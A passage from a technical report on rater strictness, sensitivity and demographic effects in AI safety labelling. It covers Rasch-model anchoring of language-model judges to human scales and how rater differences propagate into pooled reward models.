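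The model also has no discrimination term, although the topics differed widely in how often people flagged them. Raters flagged health conversations more readily than gender and sexual ones, by 0.90 logits, so the smaller gap on health could mean that Asian raters distinguished less sharply between mild and serious content. The model also assumes that members of a group differ only in general strictness, not in how they react to particular topics. If individual reactions to miscellaneous content, relative to the baseline topic, varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the *p*-value of 0.013 would rise to about 0.03.

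Some topics had very few conversations. Violence made up 1% of the 350, which is three or four conversations, and legal topics made up 3%. A racial difference in ratings of "violent content" could therefore come from one unusual conversation.

The published fit statistics suggest that the model did not use all 36,400 ratings. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both penalise extra parameters, and the difference between them depends only on the number of parameters, *k*, and the number of observations, *n*:

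BIC − AIC = *k*(ln *n* − 2).

The reported BIC and AIC are 9,933.2 and 9,716.9, a difference of 216.3. The model formula in the paper implies 30 parameters: 28 coefficients and two variances. Solving for *n* with 30 parameters gives almost exactly 10,000 ratings, whereas 36,400 ratings would require 25.4 parameters. With 36,400 ratings, the likelihood would also mean that the model gave each observed answer a probability of about 88% on average, which is hard to believe when raters disagreed so often. These figures suggest that the model was most likely fitted to a random sample of 10,000 ratings. Using all the ratings would make the interaction estimates more precise, but it would not add any raters.

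Niu and colleagues call the flag rates "detection rates", which implies that the flags are correct. Checking the flags against the dataset's expert labels would help test this, but Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, caution that the conclusions can change depending on who judges safety and who defines it.

### Combining race, gender and age

Homan and colleagues analysed a larger collection that includes the DICES-350 ratings. It has 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Their Bayesian multilevel models treat "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as ordered steps and give each rater and each conversation its own intercept.

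The paper labels its effects as odds ratios, but its models use the normal curve rather than the logistic one. The logarithms of the published figures are therefore differences in standard deviations, the same unit as *c*. The table shows results from the model without interactions. The last column is calculated from that model's estimate that strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.90 among raters with the same demographic profile.

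| Compared with White raters | Difference in strictness | 95% interval | Chance that a random member is stricter than a random White rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 | 81% |
| Indigenous | 0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 | 74% |
| Latine | 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 | 58% |
| Black | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 | 54% |
| East Asian | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 | 31% |

The spread within groups is large compared with most of the gaps between them. Knowing that one rater is Black and another is White is almost no help in predicting which is stricter overall, even though the two groups reacted very differently to the lynching conversation. The South Asian estimate is much larger, but the models have no term for country, so it may partly reflect differences between raters in India and the United States.

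Homan and colleagues conclude that ratings do not clearly vary by race alone, but they base this on a model with interactions, in which the race coefficients apply only to a baseline group of men. In the model without interactions, three of the five intervals in the table exclude 0. Niu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about race, partly because they also treat a baseline coefficient as an overall effect.

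The two papers also group raters differently. Niu and colleagues found that Asian raters flagged the most, but Homan and colleagues separate South Asian raters, who flagged far more than White raters, from East Asian raters, who flagged less. An "Asian" average therefore depends on which Asian raters are in the sample. Niu and colleagues combined Black raters with Latine and multiracial raters, so they could easily have missed a reaction to racial content that only Black raters shared.

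Niu and colleagues found no clear effect of gender or age. In the larger dataset, the effect of gender depended on race. East Asian women flagged less than the separate effects of race and gender would predict, by 0.77 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 1.46). South Asian women flagged more, by 0.45, but that interval runs from −0.14 to 1.04. Older raters flagged less. (One passage in the paper says that older raters gave *fewer* "safe" ratings, but the coefficients and the paper's discussion say otherwise.)

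Adding the interactions barely improved predictions. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, the expected log predictive density, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings, rose from −47,374 to −47,349. On average, that is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each observed answer by about 1.0003. The interactions may still be real, but they do little to predict how a particular person will rate a conversation.

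### Race and the degree of harm

Homan and colleagues also tested whether racial groups respond differently to how harmful a conversation is, a possibility that the model of Niu and colleagues leaves out. The test measures sensitivity against the judgment of experts, who had classed 656 of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

An earlier comparison of two phases of data collection suggested that raters of colour reacted more strongly than White raters to unsafe content. The later phase had more unsafe conversations, but it also used mostly different raters. The direct test found clear evidence of a stronger reaction only among Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 for White raters.

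Part of that contrast comes from the percentage scale, because White raters started from a lower rate. Under the published coefficients, a White rater who started at 20% would rise to about 39%, so the difference in slopes is smaller than it looks in the raw figures. That difference also depends on only ten Indigenous raters, whose backgrounds ranged from Alaska Native to Pacific Islander.

Letting individual raters respond differently to the degree of harm improved the predictive score by 39. Adding all the interactions between race and other characteristics then improved it by only 4. The slopes of individual raters' responses had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Indigenous raters' average slope was 0.23 higher than White raters', and every other group's average was within 0.14 of the White average. So most of the variation in how people respond to harm was between individuals rather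 than racial groups.

### Comments about a rater's own group

Two earlier studies of hate speech tested whether raters' thresholds change with the group a comment targets. Sachdeva and colleagues used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to study what they call "annotator identity sensitivity". In this report's terms, these are differences in strictness associated with an annotator's identity.

They first fitted separate Rasch models to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, with the question difficulties held constant. For each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds, they calculated

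lean = *α*<sub>white-targeting</sub> − *α*<sub>Black-targeting</sub>.

A positive lean means the annotator is stricter on comments targeting Black people. The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators (*p* = 0.00013). When the target was Black, the odds of giving a higher rating were multiplied by 1.42 for the typical Black annotator and by 0.97 for the typical white annotator.

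The informative result is the difference of 0.38 between the two groups. The white annotators' median near 0 does not show that they were even-handed. Most of the pool was white, and any reaction shared by the whole pool becomes part of the comments' scores, so a white median near 0 was almost inevitable.

Individual leans were very noisy. The white-targeting set had 7,333 annotations, an average of at most 1.7 for each of the 4,276 annotators. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not clearly by income or education. Liberals, for example, were stricter than conservatives on comments targeting Black people.

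A second model gave each annotator an adjustment for each target group. Most of these adjustments were not significantly different from 0. Sachdeva and colleagues checked whether multiple comparisons could explain their results by looking only at annotators with *p* < 0.10, and they found the same racial pattern. This check is weak because two tests for each of 4,276 people would give about 855 results below 0.10 by chance if the *p*-values were evenly spread, although many here were close to 1.

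The strongest evidence comes from a model with one term for every combination of eight annotator groups and eight target groups, fitted to 55,603 annotations. The 64 terms jointly improved the fit (*p* = 0.000000076). Annotators tended to give higher ratings to comments about their own group. This effect was significant for white (*p* = 0.0001), Black (*p* = 0.0007), Middle Eastern (*p* = 0.021) and Asian annotators (*p* = 0.022), but not for Latinx, Native American or Pacific Islander annotators. The white and Black results remain significant after a strict correction for all 64 tests. Most terms for comments about other groups were small and not significant.

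These *p*-values are probably too low, because the model treats ten answers about one comment as independent. The annotators also identified the targets themselves, with only moderate agreement, and their own identity may have affected whom they thought a comment was about. Still, a single threshold per group would not easily explain the results, because it would raise or lower ratings for every target. Annotators might see more harm in attacks on their own group or apply a lower threshold to those attacks, and the results are compatible with either.

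The other study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tested whether strictness depends on what raters believe about the targeted group. Its 857 American participants rated the warmth and competence of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each set of seven posts, which gave each participant eight scores for their tendency to flag posts as hate speech.

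Participants were more likely to flag posts about groups they considered competent. Each point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with an increase of 0.07 logits in the score (*p* < 0.001). The difference between the bottom and top of the scale is about 0.5 logits, enough to raise the chance of a flag from 50% to 62%. Perceived warmth had no clear effect.

The method is precise enough to compare averages but not individual raters. With seven yes/no answers, a rater's score has a margin of error of about 1.5 logits either way, even in the most precise case, when the rater has a 50% chance of flagging each post. The researchers also chose posts on which expert annotators disagreed, so the effect may be smaller on plainly hateful or plainly harmless material. Because each model has its own zero point, the scores can't show whether participants as a whole demanded stronger evidence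 for posts about some groups than for others.

### How much rater traits explain

A newer dataset, from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), lets researchers compare the effects of rater traits with those of content. The researchers chose 150 prompts, mostly borderline, and had the same 100 people in the United States rate every one. Raters scored from 0 to 100 how much harm an AI system could cause by answering each prompt helpfully.

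Ten demographic traits and three psychological factors explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Adding interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they concerned crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%. Adding traits and their interactions with prompt features raised this to about 30%.

The largest trait-by-prompt interaction was only 0.036, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Race had no significant effect by itself, but White raters' scores rose slightly more than other raters' when a prompt involved harm to children, crime or self-harm. Comparing racial averages would not reveal this pattern. But Li and colleagues selected 21 significant interactions from more than 800 candidates, and *p*-values calculated after such selection are too small.

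The trait model had an intercept for each prompt but not for each rater, so it treated 15,000 ratings from 100 people as independent information about traits. If lasting differences between raters made up 15% of the variance, the standard errors would need to be almost five times as large. The rise from 2.3% to 6.9% may also be mostly overfitting. The larger model used 24 predictors, and 24 random predictors would explain about a quarter of the differences among 100 raters on average. The prompt model may also overfit, since it used 42 features to describe 150 prompts.

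Differences between individuals did help prediction. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points. With the average ratings of all participants instead, the error was about 25 points. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict the person was or which part of the scale they used. A person's own ratings are still probably a better guide to their standards than a list of their traits.

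### Small subgroups and dependent ratings

Dividing raters by several characteristics quickly leaves too few people in each subgroup to compare. Niu and colleagues plot the strictness of 28 combinations of race, gender and age, but the dataset has only 104 raters, an average of fewer than four per combination. If individual raters' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 1 logit and there were no underlying differences between subgroups, the strictest and most lenient subgroups would still differ by about 2 logits on average by chance.

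The intervals from a Bayesian model can make this problem visible, but the model does not remove it. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with at most a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to report content as unsafe. The interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference. For some combinations of race and education, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 25, which means the ratings provide almost no information.

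Because each person gives many ratings, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test that randomly reassigns demographic profiles among raters while keeping each rater's answers together.

An analyst could adapt this test to group-by-content differences. They would first fit the model without the interaction and calculate the residuals, which are how much more or less each rater flagged each topic than the model predicted. The test statistic is how much the groups' average residuals differ across topics. Because the model already accounts for each rater's general strictness, a constant gap between groups should not produce a significant result.

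A better analysis of DICES-350 would use all 36,400 ratings, keep Black raters as a separate group and let individual raters react differently to each topic. About 88 of the conversations concern race. If individual raters' reactions to these conversations varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the 95% interval on the difference between the 23 Black and 25 White raters would extend at least 0.3 logits either way. The study could probably detect an extra gap of 0.6 logits on racial content, but it could easily miss one of 0.2.

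## Placing language-model raters on the human scale

Language models now supply many safety labels, and their thresholds can differ from people's, just as thresholds can differ between groups of people. *DT-Guard* (2026) collected 1.9 million samples to train its safety classifier and used a language model, GLM-5.1, to annotate them. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, bases its reference labels on agreement among five language models.

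Developers usually check a language model's safety labels by measuring how often they match human ones. In BabelSafe the average agreement was 81.6%, but that figure doesn't show whether the models flag more than people do. Suppose people flag 300 of 1,000 replies. A model could reach 81.6% agreement by missing 92 of those and flagging 92 others, in which case it would flag 30% of replies, just as people do. It could also reach 81.6% by flagging all 300 plus 184 others, for a flag rate of 48%.

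*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators. Kappa rose to 0.67 when near misses counted as partial agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that many differences come from borderline cases rather than a systematic fault in the model. But a shifted threshold mostly changes the labels of borderline cases, so the pattern is also compatible with a systematic difference in strictness.

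Agreement among models is no safer a guide, because the models may share a threshold. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models judging conversations for non-violent crime disagreed on 84 of every 1,000, while three people disagreed on 301. The researchers also read 91 conversations on which the human and model majorities differed, and found that the people had made systematic mistakes, such as flagging death threats with no identifiable target. When a model's ratings differ from people's, the model is therefore not always wrong.

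### Fixing the scale at human values

Anchoring measures a language model's threshold on a scale defined only by human ratings. The analyst first fits the many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings, then fixes each item's harm *θ* and each question's difficulty *δ* at the estimated values. The analyst then fits the same formula to the language model's ratings, estimating only that model's threshold *α* and the category steps *τ*.

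For example, suppose equal numbers of comments have *θ* − *δ* values of −1, 0 and 1 on a yes/no question. A rater with an *α* of 0 would flag half of them. If a language model flags 61%, its *α* is about −0.5, the value at which the formula predicts that rate.

The steps are left free, rather than fixed at their human values, because models may use a scale differently from people. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations and avoided the top score of 5. If the steps were fixed at their human values, a model that only avoids the end of the scale could seem to have a high threshold.

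### Nine models on the hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol anchored nine language models to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They estimated thresholds from 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. For analyses that needed more variety, they used 5,990 other comments, each with at least four human raters. All nine models had a lower *α* than the median human, so they flagged more readily. The third column below shows each published *α* converted to a probability, and the last shows the model's score on a general capability index.

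| Model | *α* | Chance of a flag when a rater with *α* = 0 has a 50% chance | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% | 33.3 |
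| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% | 14.5 |

These models would probably have passed an ordinary agreement check. Weighted kappa between a model and the median human answer, averaged over the nine models, ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 across the ten questions. The models also agreed with one another more than people did on every question except the one about genocide.

The smallest gaps from the median human are uncertain. The Rasch model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent. If the residuals for those answers had a correlation of 0.3, the margins of error would be almost twice as wide as the model implies. GPT-5.4 may therefore not differ from the median human, but Llama 3.3 70B almost certainly does.

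Across 33 models, the threshold rose with general capability (*r* = 0.52), so the more capable models tended to be less strict and closer to the median human. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.22 to 0.73, but it should be wider because 15 of the models come from just two developers. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest the cause may be changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgment of nuance, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

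### Differences that a single threshold misses

The models ordered the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, without anchoring, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.916 with the human scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the two scales put about 13% of comment pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 30% for the two scales of racism that Cucco and colleagues found among their annotators. Some of the 13% must be noise, since many of these comments had only a few human raters. Comparing thresholds makes sense only when the orders are this similar.

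The gap depended on the question. Of 90 terms that let a model's threshold change with the question, 30 were significant. All nine models said yes to "Does this comment contain hate speech?" more readily than their overall thresholds predict, and they were generally more reluctant on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment crudely told an immigrant to learn the language, and about 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol infer that the models read the most severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly. The gap would therefore be larger than the table suggests in a project that collects only the general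 label.

Question order also affected some models' thresholds. Putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last significantly raised the thresholds of the four models with the lowest capability scores. The odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, with the other two in between. For GPT-OSS 120B, a 50% chance would fall to 35%, and its *α* would rise from −0.76 to about −0.15, higher than the *α* of GPT-5.4 with the original order. A threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Asking one question at a time changed most thresholds by less than 0.2, but MiniMax M2.5's fell from −0.40 to −1.03.

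The models' ratings also depended on which group a comment targeted, as human raters' ratings do. Of 126 terms for combinations of model and target group, 82 were significant. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than its overall threshold predicts, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models had higher thresholds than predicted, and the less capable models had lower ones.

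All nine comparisons use the same human scores, so the nine results for Muslims are not independent evidence of bias in the models. If the corpus's raters, most of whom were White, underestimated how hateful comments about Muslims were, every model would appear to have a low threshold for them.

### Limits of the hate speech results

The anchored model assumes that language models and people discriminate equally well. A language model with a steeper slope than people would seem to flag too readily on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones. This could partly explain why language models seem to flag too rarely on violence and genocide, the two hardest questions on the human scale. It can't explain the result for the hate speech question, which is slightly harder than the dehumanisation question but shows the opposite effect. Testing this would require estimating a separate slope for each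 language model.

The evidence also comes from a single corpus of social media comments, mostly in English. It doesn't show how the same models would rate chatbot replies or dangerous medical advice. Each model gave only one answer per comment, although its answers can vary under the default settings. As Sachdeva and Boudol argue, this should hardly affect the average threshold across so many comments, but a single answer can't show how often a model would change its label for a given comment.

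The median human is not a correct standard. A model with an *α* of −0.5 might match one group of raters closely and differ from another. A model's *α*, like a human rater's, includes any general perceptual shift.

### Other studies of language-model judges

Researchers have mostly applied item response models to judgments of quality. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten older language models with expert essay raters. More recent work adds checks that the hate speech study lacks.

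*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests whether a judge is consistent before comparing it with people. Seven models rated summaries, dialogues, answers and images using an original prompt and three versions altered with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. A graded response model gave each version its own discrimination and cutoffs. The paper then measures how much the spread of estimated quality within each score varied between versions, and treats variation below 10% as acceptable. For summary fluency, the variation was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini. No model was consistent enough on every criterion.

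The second stage of that method is less useful for finding a shifted threshold. It compares the distributions of estimated quality from a model and from people. If their ranges are similar, it takes a large distance between the distributions as a sign that the model is more lenient or strict. But the method fixes each judge's quality scale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a judge lowered every cutoff by the same amount, the estimated cutoffs would shift but the quality estimates would not. Anchoring avoids this because the values from human raters fix the zero point.

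*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did use human scores to fix the zero point. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from 0.7 to 0 moved a model's average by no more than 9 points. This supports using one answer per item to estimate an average threshold. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 had a much larger effect, lowering the average mark by 133 points.

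Correcting a model's average score does not make its individual judgments match people's. Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it from the model's scores on the rest. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. For one harsh model, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark of 600 fell from 56% to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

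*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measures how far ratings of each summary fall from the predictions of a Rasch model that already accounts for thresholds, separately for people and for language models. Three experts and the seven largest language models agreed fairly well about quality (a rank correlation of 0.69), but hardly at all about which summaries produced unpredictable ratings (0.09). The second figure is probably too low, because an average over three experts is very noisy.

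*"You" Is Not Toxic* compares safety labels from the model Haiku with human votes, using a cutoff for the votes that flags as many comments as Haiku does. This removes any overall difference in threshold. Haiku's flag rate still rose with a comment's depth in a thread, while the human rate stayed almost flat. The gap between them grew by 1.01 percentage points per level, and no single correction to the threshold could remove this difference.

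### Checking a model before mixing its labels with human ones

The following procedure combines anchoring with these other checks.

1. Collect anchor items from the project's own content, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and have many people from each relevant group rate them under the project's guidelines. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to estimate an offset, but yes/no labels carry less information. With 100 fairly borderline items and one yes/no question, the 95% margin on *α* is about ±0.44 logits, too wide to distinguish four of the nine models above from a rater at 0. With 400 items it is about ±0.22.
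2. Run the model on the anchors with the exact version, prompt and settings planned for the full job. Repeat this with the questions reversed and the instructions reworded, and count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 8 of the 70 hate speech comments, and treating a refusal as "safe" would raise its apparent threshold.
3. Fix the anchors' harm at the human values, then estimate the model's threshold and category steps. Compare its predicted and actual flag rates on mild and severe items, because opposite errors at the two ends suggest a different slope.
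4. Compare the threshold with those of each human group, as well as with the overall median.
5. Test whether the gap changes with the question, the topic or the group targeted. If the items are AI outputs, also test whether it changes with the model that wrote them. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 logits, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% chance of winning.
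6. If the gap is about the same everywhere, correct for it and check the result on human-rated items that played no part in the estimate. If it varies, use human labels for the content where it is largest. More labels from the same model won't help, since, as Katoch and colleagues point out, they only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.
7. Record which labels came from the model, and rerun the anchors after every update. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of five version changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100.

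## What each explanation implies for a reward model

A reward model gives each output one score, although it is trained on ratings from people who judge outputs differently. Some of their differences cancel out in training and others become part of the score, depending on whether raters differ in threshold, sensitivity or perception, and on whether they compared two outputs or judged one at a time.

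In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard model of these choices, the Bradley-Terry model, as

P(*y* beats *y′*) = *G*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)),

where *r* is the reward and *G* is the logistic function. Ideally, further training then makes the language model give response *y* with a probability proportional to

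*π*(*y*) × exp(*βr*(*y*)),

where *π*(*y*) is the probability before this training and *β* controls how strongly the rewards change it. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt makes no difference. Some projects train instead on harm scores or safe/unsafe labels for single responses.

### What cancels when one rater compares two responses

Paired comparisons remove the effect of both a rater's threshold and any extra harm the rater sees in everything. A strict rater and a lenient one who are otherwise alike will therefore make the same choices, so a reward model trained on those choices will not reflect the difference in strictness.

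Sensitivity does not cancel, because it multiplies the difference in harm. If two responses differ by one unit of harm and the noise is logistic, a rater with a slope of 2 picks the safer one 88% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

A content-specific shift cancels only if both responses contain that content. Suppose 70% of raters see two responses as equally harmful, but the other 30% see one as worse by 1.5 standard deviations of rater noise because it contains a coded insult. Those 30% choose the response without the insult 86% of the time, so the whole pool chooses it 61% of the time. If both responses contained the insult, the pool would choose each one 50% of the time, and the reward model would learn nothing about the insult from that pair.

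| Raters differ in | One rater compares two responses | Raters judge single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, or harm seen in everything | Cancels | Shifts all of a rater's answers |
| Sensitivity | Changes how much each choice counts | Changes how steeply flags rise with harm |
| Harm seen in some content | Cancels only if both responses contain it | Shifts answers about that content |

### Pooling safe/unsafe labels

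Differences in strictness do affect single labels, but they often do little damage if the project assigns raters at random. Suppose all raters have a slope of 1, and their thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in units of rater noise. A rater with an average threshold flags an item with probability Φ(*θ*). Across the pool, the variation in thresholds adds to the noise, so the probability is

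Φ(*θ*/√(1 + 1²)) = Φ(0.71*θ*).

At a *θ* of 1, the pool flags the item 76% of the time, compared with 84% for the average rater. At a *θ* of −1, the figures are 24% and 16%. The pooled curve is flatter, but items that are more harmful still get more flags. If the reward is the pooled curve's score, 0.71*θ*, a developer can offset the flattening by raising *β* by 41%.

The order can change if raters agree about the threshold on one topic but not on another. If all raters have the same threshold, 84% of them flag an item with a *θ* of 1. Only 80% flag a more harmful item, with a *θ* of 1.2, on a more contested topic where their thresholds have the spread above.

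A pooled rate can also hide two groups with very different views. Suppose 70% of raters flag a response 20% of the time and the other 30% flag it 90% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%, so a majority vote in a large pool would label the response safe. With five randomly chosen raters, the vote is "unsafe" only about a third of the time. Training on the 41% rate instead of the vote keeps more information, but a borderline response that everyone flags 41% of the time would get the same target.

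If the minority simply has a lower threshold, 41% is a fair summary of how often people in the pool object. If the minority recognises a harm that the majority misses, the label is wrong about the content, and more ratings from the same pool will not correct it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that pooling could make reward models overconfident about this kind of contested content. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset. Each post had three raters, so a two-to-one split could reflect different thresholds or one rater misreading the post.

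### When strict raters see different items

Random assignment keeps strict raters from being systematically assigned to particular items. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the share of randomly drawn raters who choose an answer is an unbiased estimate of the population's share, *p*, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* for *m* raters. With five raters and a population share of 41%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. These errors average out over many items.

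Errors from uneven assignment of raters do not average out. Suppose half the raters are strict, with a threshold of −0.5, and half are lenient, with a threshold of 0.5. When an item's *θ* is 0, strict raters flag it 69% of the time and lenient raters 31%. If strict raters supply 80% of the labels for an old chatbot's replies and 20% of those for a new one's, the old chatbot's replies get flagged 61% of the time and the new one's 39%, even if all the replies are equally harmful. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to treat the new chatbot's style as safer. *QuMAB* (2025) describes the same danger for consensus labels when different people rate different items.

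The damage depends on how developers use the scores. If strict raters handle all the medical prompts, the reward model may lower its score for every response to those prompts by the same amount. This has no effect when training compares responses to the same prompt, but a safety filter that applies one cutoff to all topics will block too much medical content.

An analyst can correct for uneven assignment only if the dataset records who gave each rating and some shared items link the raters. Many datasets don't identify the raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, contains combined scores without annotator identities.

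### How sensitivity becomes a weight

Raters who respond more sharply to harm have more influence on a pooled reward model, even if nobody gives them extra weight. Suppose half the raters think response X is worse than Y by one unit and the other half think the opposite. If the first half have a slope of 2 and the second half a slope of 0.5, the raters as a group call X worse 63% of the time, instead of the 50% they would with equal slopes.

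Some models make this weighting explicit. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley-Terry model that multiply the difference between two items' scores by each annotator's precision, *γ*. An annotator with a very small *γ* chooses almost at random, so the model gives their choices little weight. When two items have nearly equal scores, a choice by an annotator with a *γ* of 2 has four times as much influence on the estimate as one by an annotator with a *γ* of 0.5.

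As with separate slopes in the two-parameter model, this reduces the influence of careless raters but can also silence a careful minority. Suppose the minority's harm scale has a correlation of 0.6 with the majority's, as the two scales of racism in the study by Cucco and colleagues did. Everyone has a discrimination of 2 on their own scale. If the majority's scale serves as the reference, a minority rater's discrimination appears to be

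(2 × 0.6)/√(1 + 2² × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.64.

If each flag counts in proportion to this figure, a minority that makes up 30% of the raters gets 12% of the total weight. These raters would appear insensitive in the model, even though they are as good as the majority at detecting the harm they recognise. Selecting raters by how well they match a reference label carries the same risk.

Agreement among the minority raters can reveal the mistake, as it can with raters who misfit the Rasch model. Two careless raters, each with a true discrimination of 0.64, would have a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.29. Two of the minority raters above would correlate at 0.80 because they respond to the same features of the content.

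Weighting raters by consistency doesn't rely on the majority's labels, but it can shift the pool's strictness. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed the PLURIHARMS ratings and looked for people who gave different scores to similar prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

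Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings systematically more permissive. Another explanation is that strict raters look consistent because they give many scores near 100, which leaves little room for differences. The study also used only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. Its basic measure counts any difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. If the ratio in the harm analysis follows the same rule, a rater who correctly scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

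Some inconsistent answers deserve less weight. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Differences between groups in threshold, sensitivity or perception wouldn't explain why one person's scores varied this much.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

When raters disagree about which response is worse, a reward model has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the other responses. The result applies whenever the model's input omits something that affects the choices, such as the rater's identity.

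Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. This is because each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its observed average, and the predicted chance rises with the response's reward. They trace the equality back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that everyone's choices follow a single set of scores.

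Borda counts give little weight to how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters see response A as less harmful than response B by one unit, and 30% see it as more harmful by four. On average, raters see A as half a unit more harmful than B. But the pool chooses A as the safer response 53% of the time, so A gets the higher reward. If the minority saw A as 40 units worse instead of four, the percentage would hardly change, because those raters already reject A almost every time.

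This can be an advantage or a disadvantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and don't need it. But they warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden differences add independent noise with the same distribution to every response. A content-specific shift violates this condition because it affects only some responses. Differences in strictness don't affect the ranking because they cancel in each comparison.

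The ranking also depends on which responses the project included. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, but raising the third response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second, even with unlimited data.

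Taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes the reward follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. A 53% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so the vote discards most of the evidence that a minority objects.

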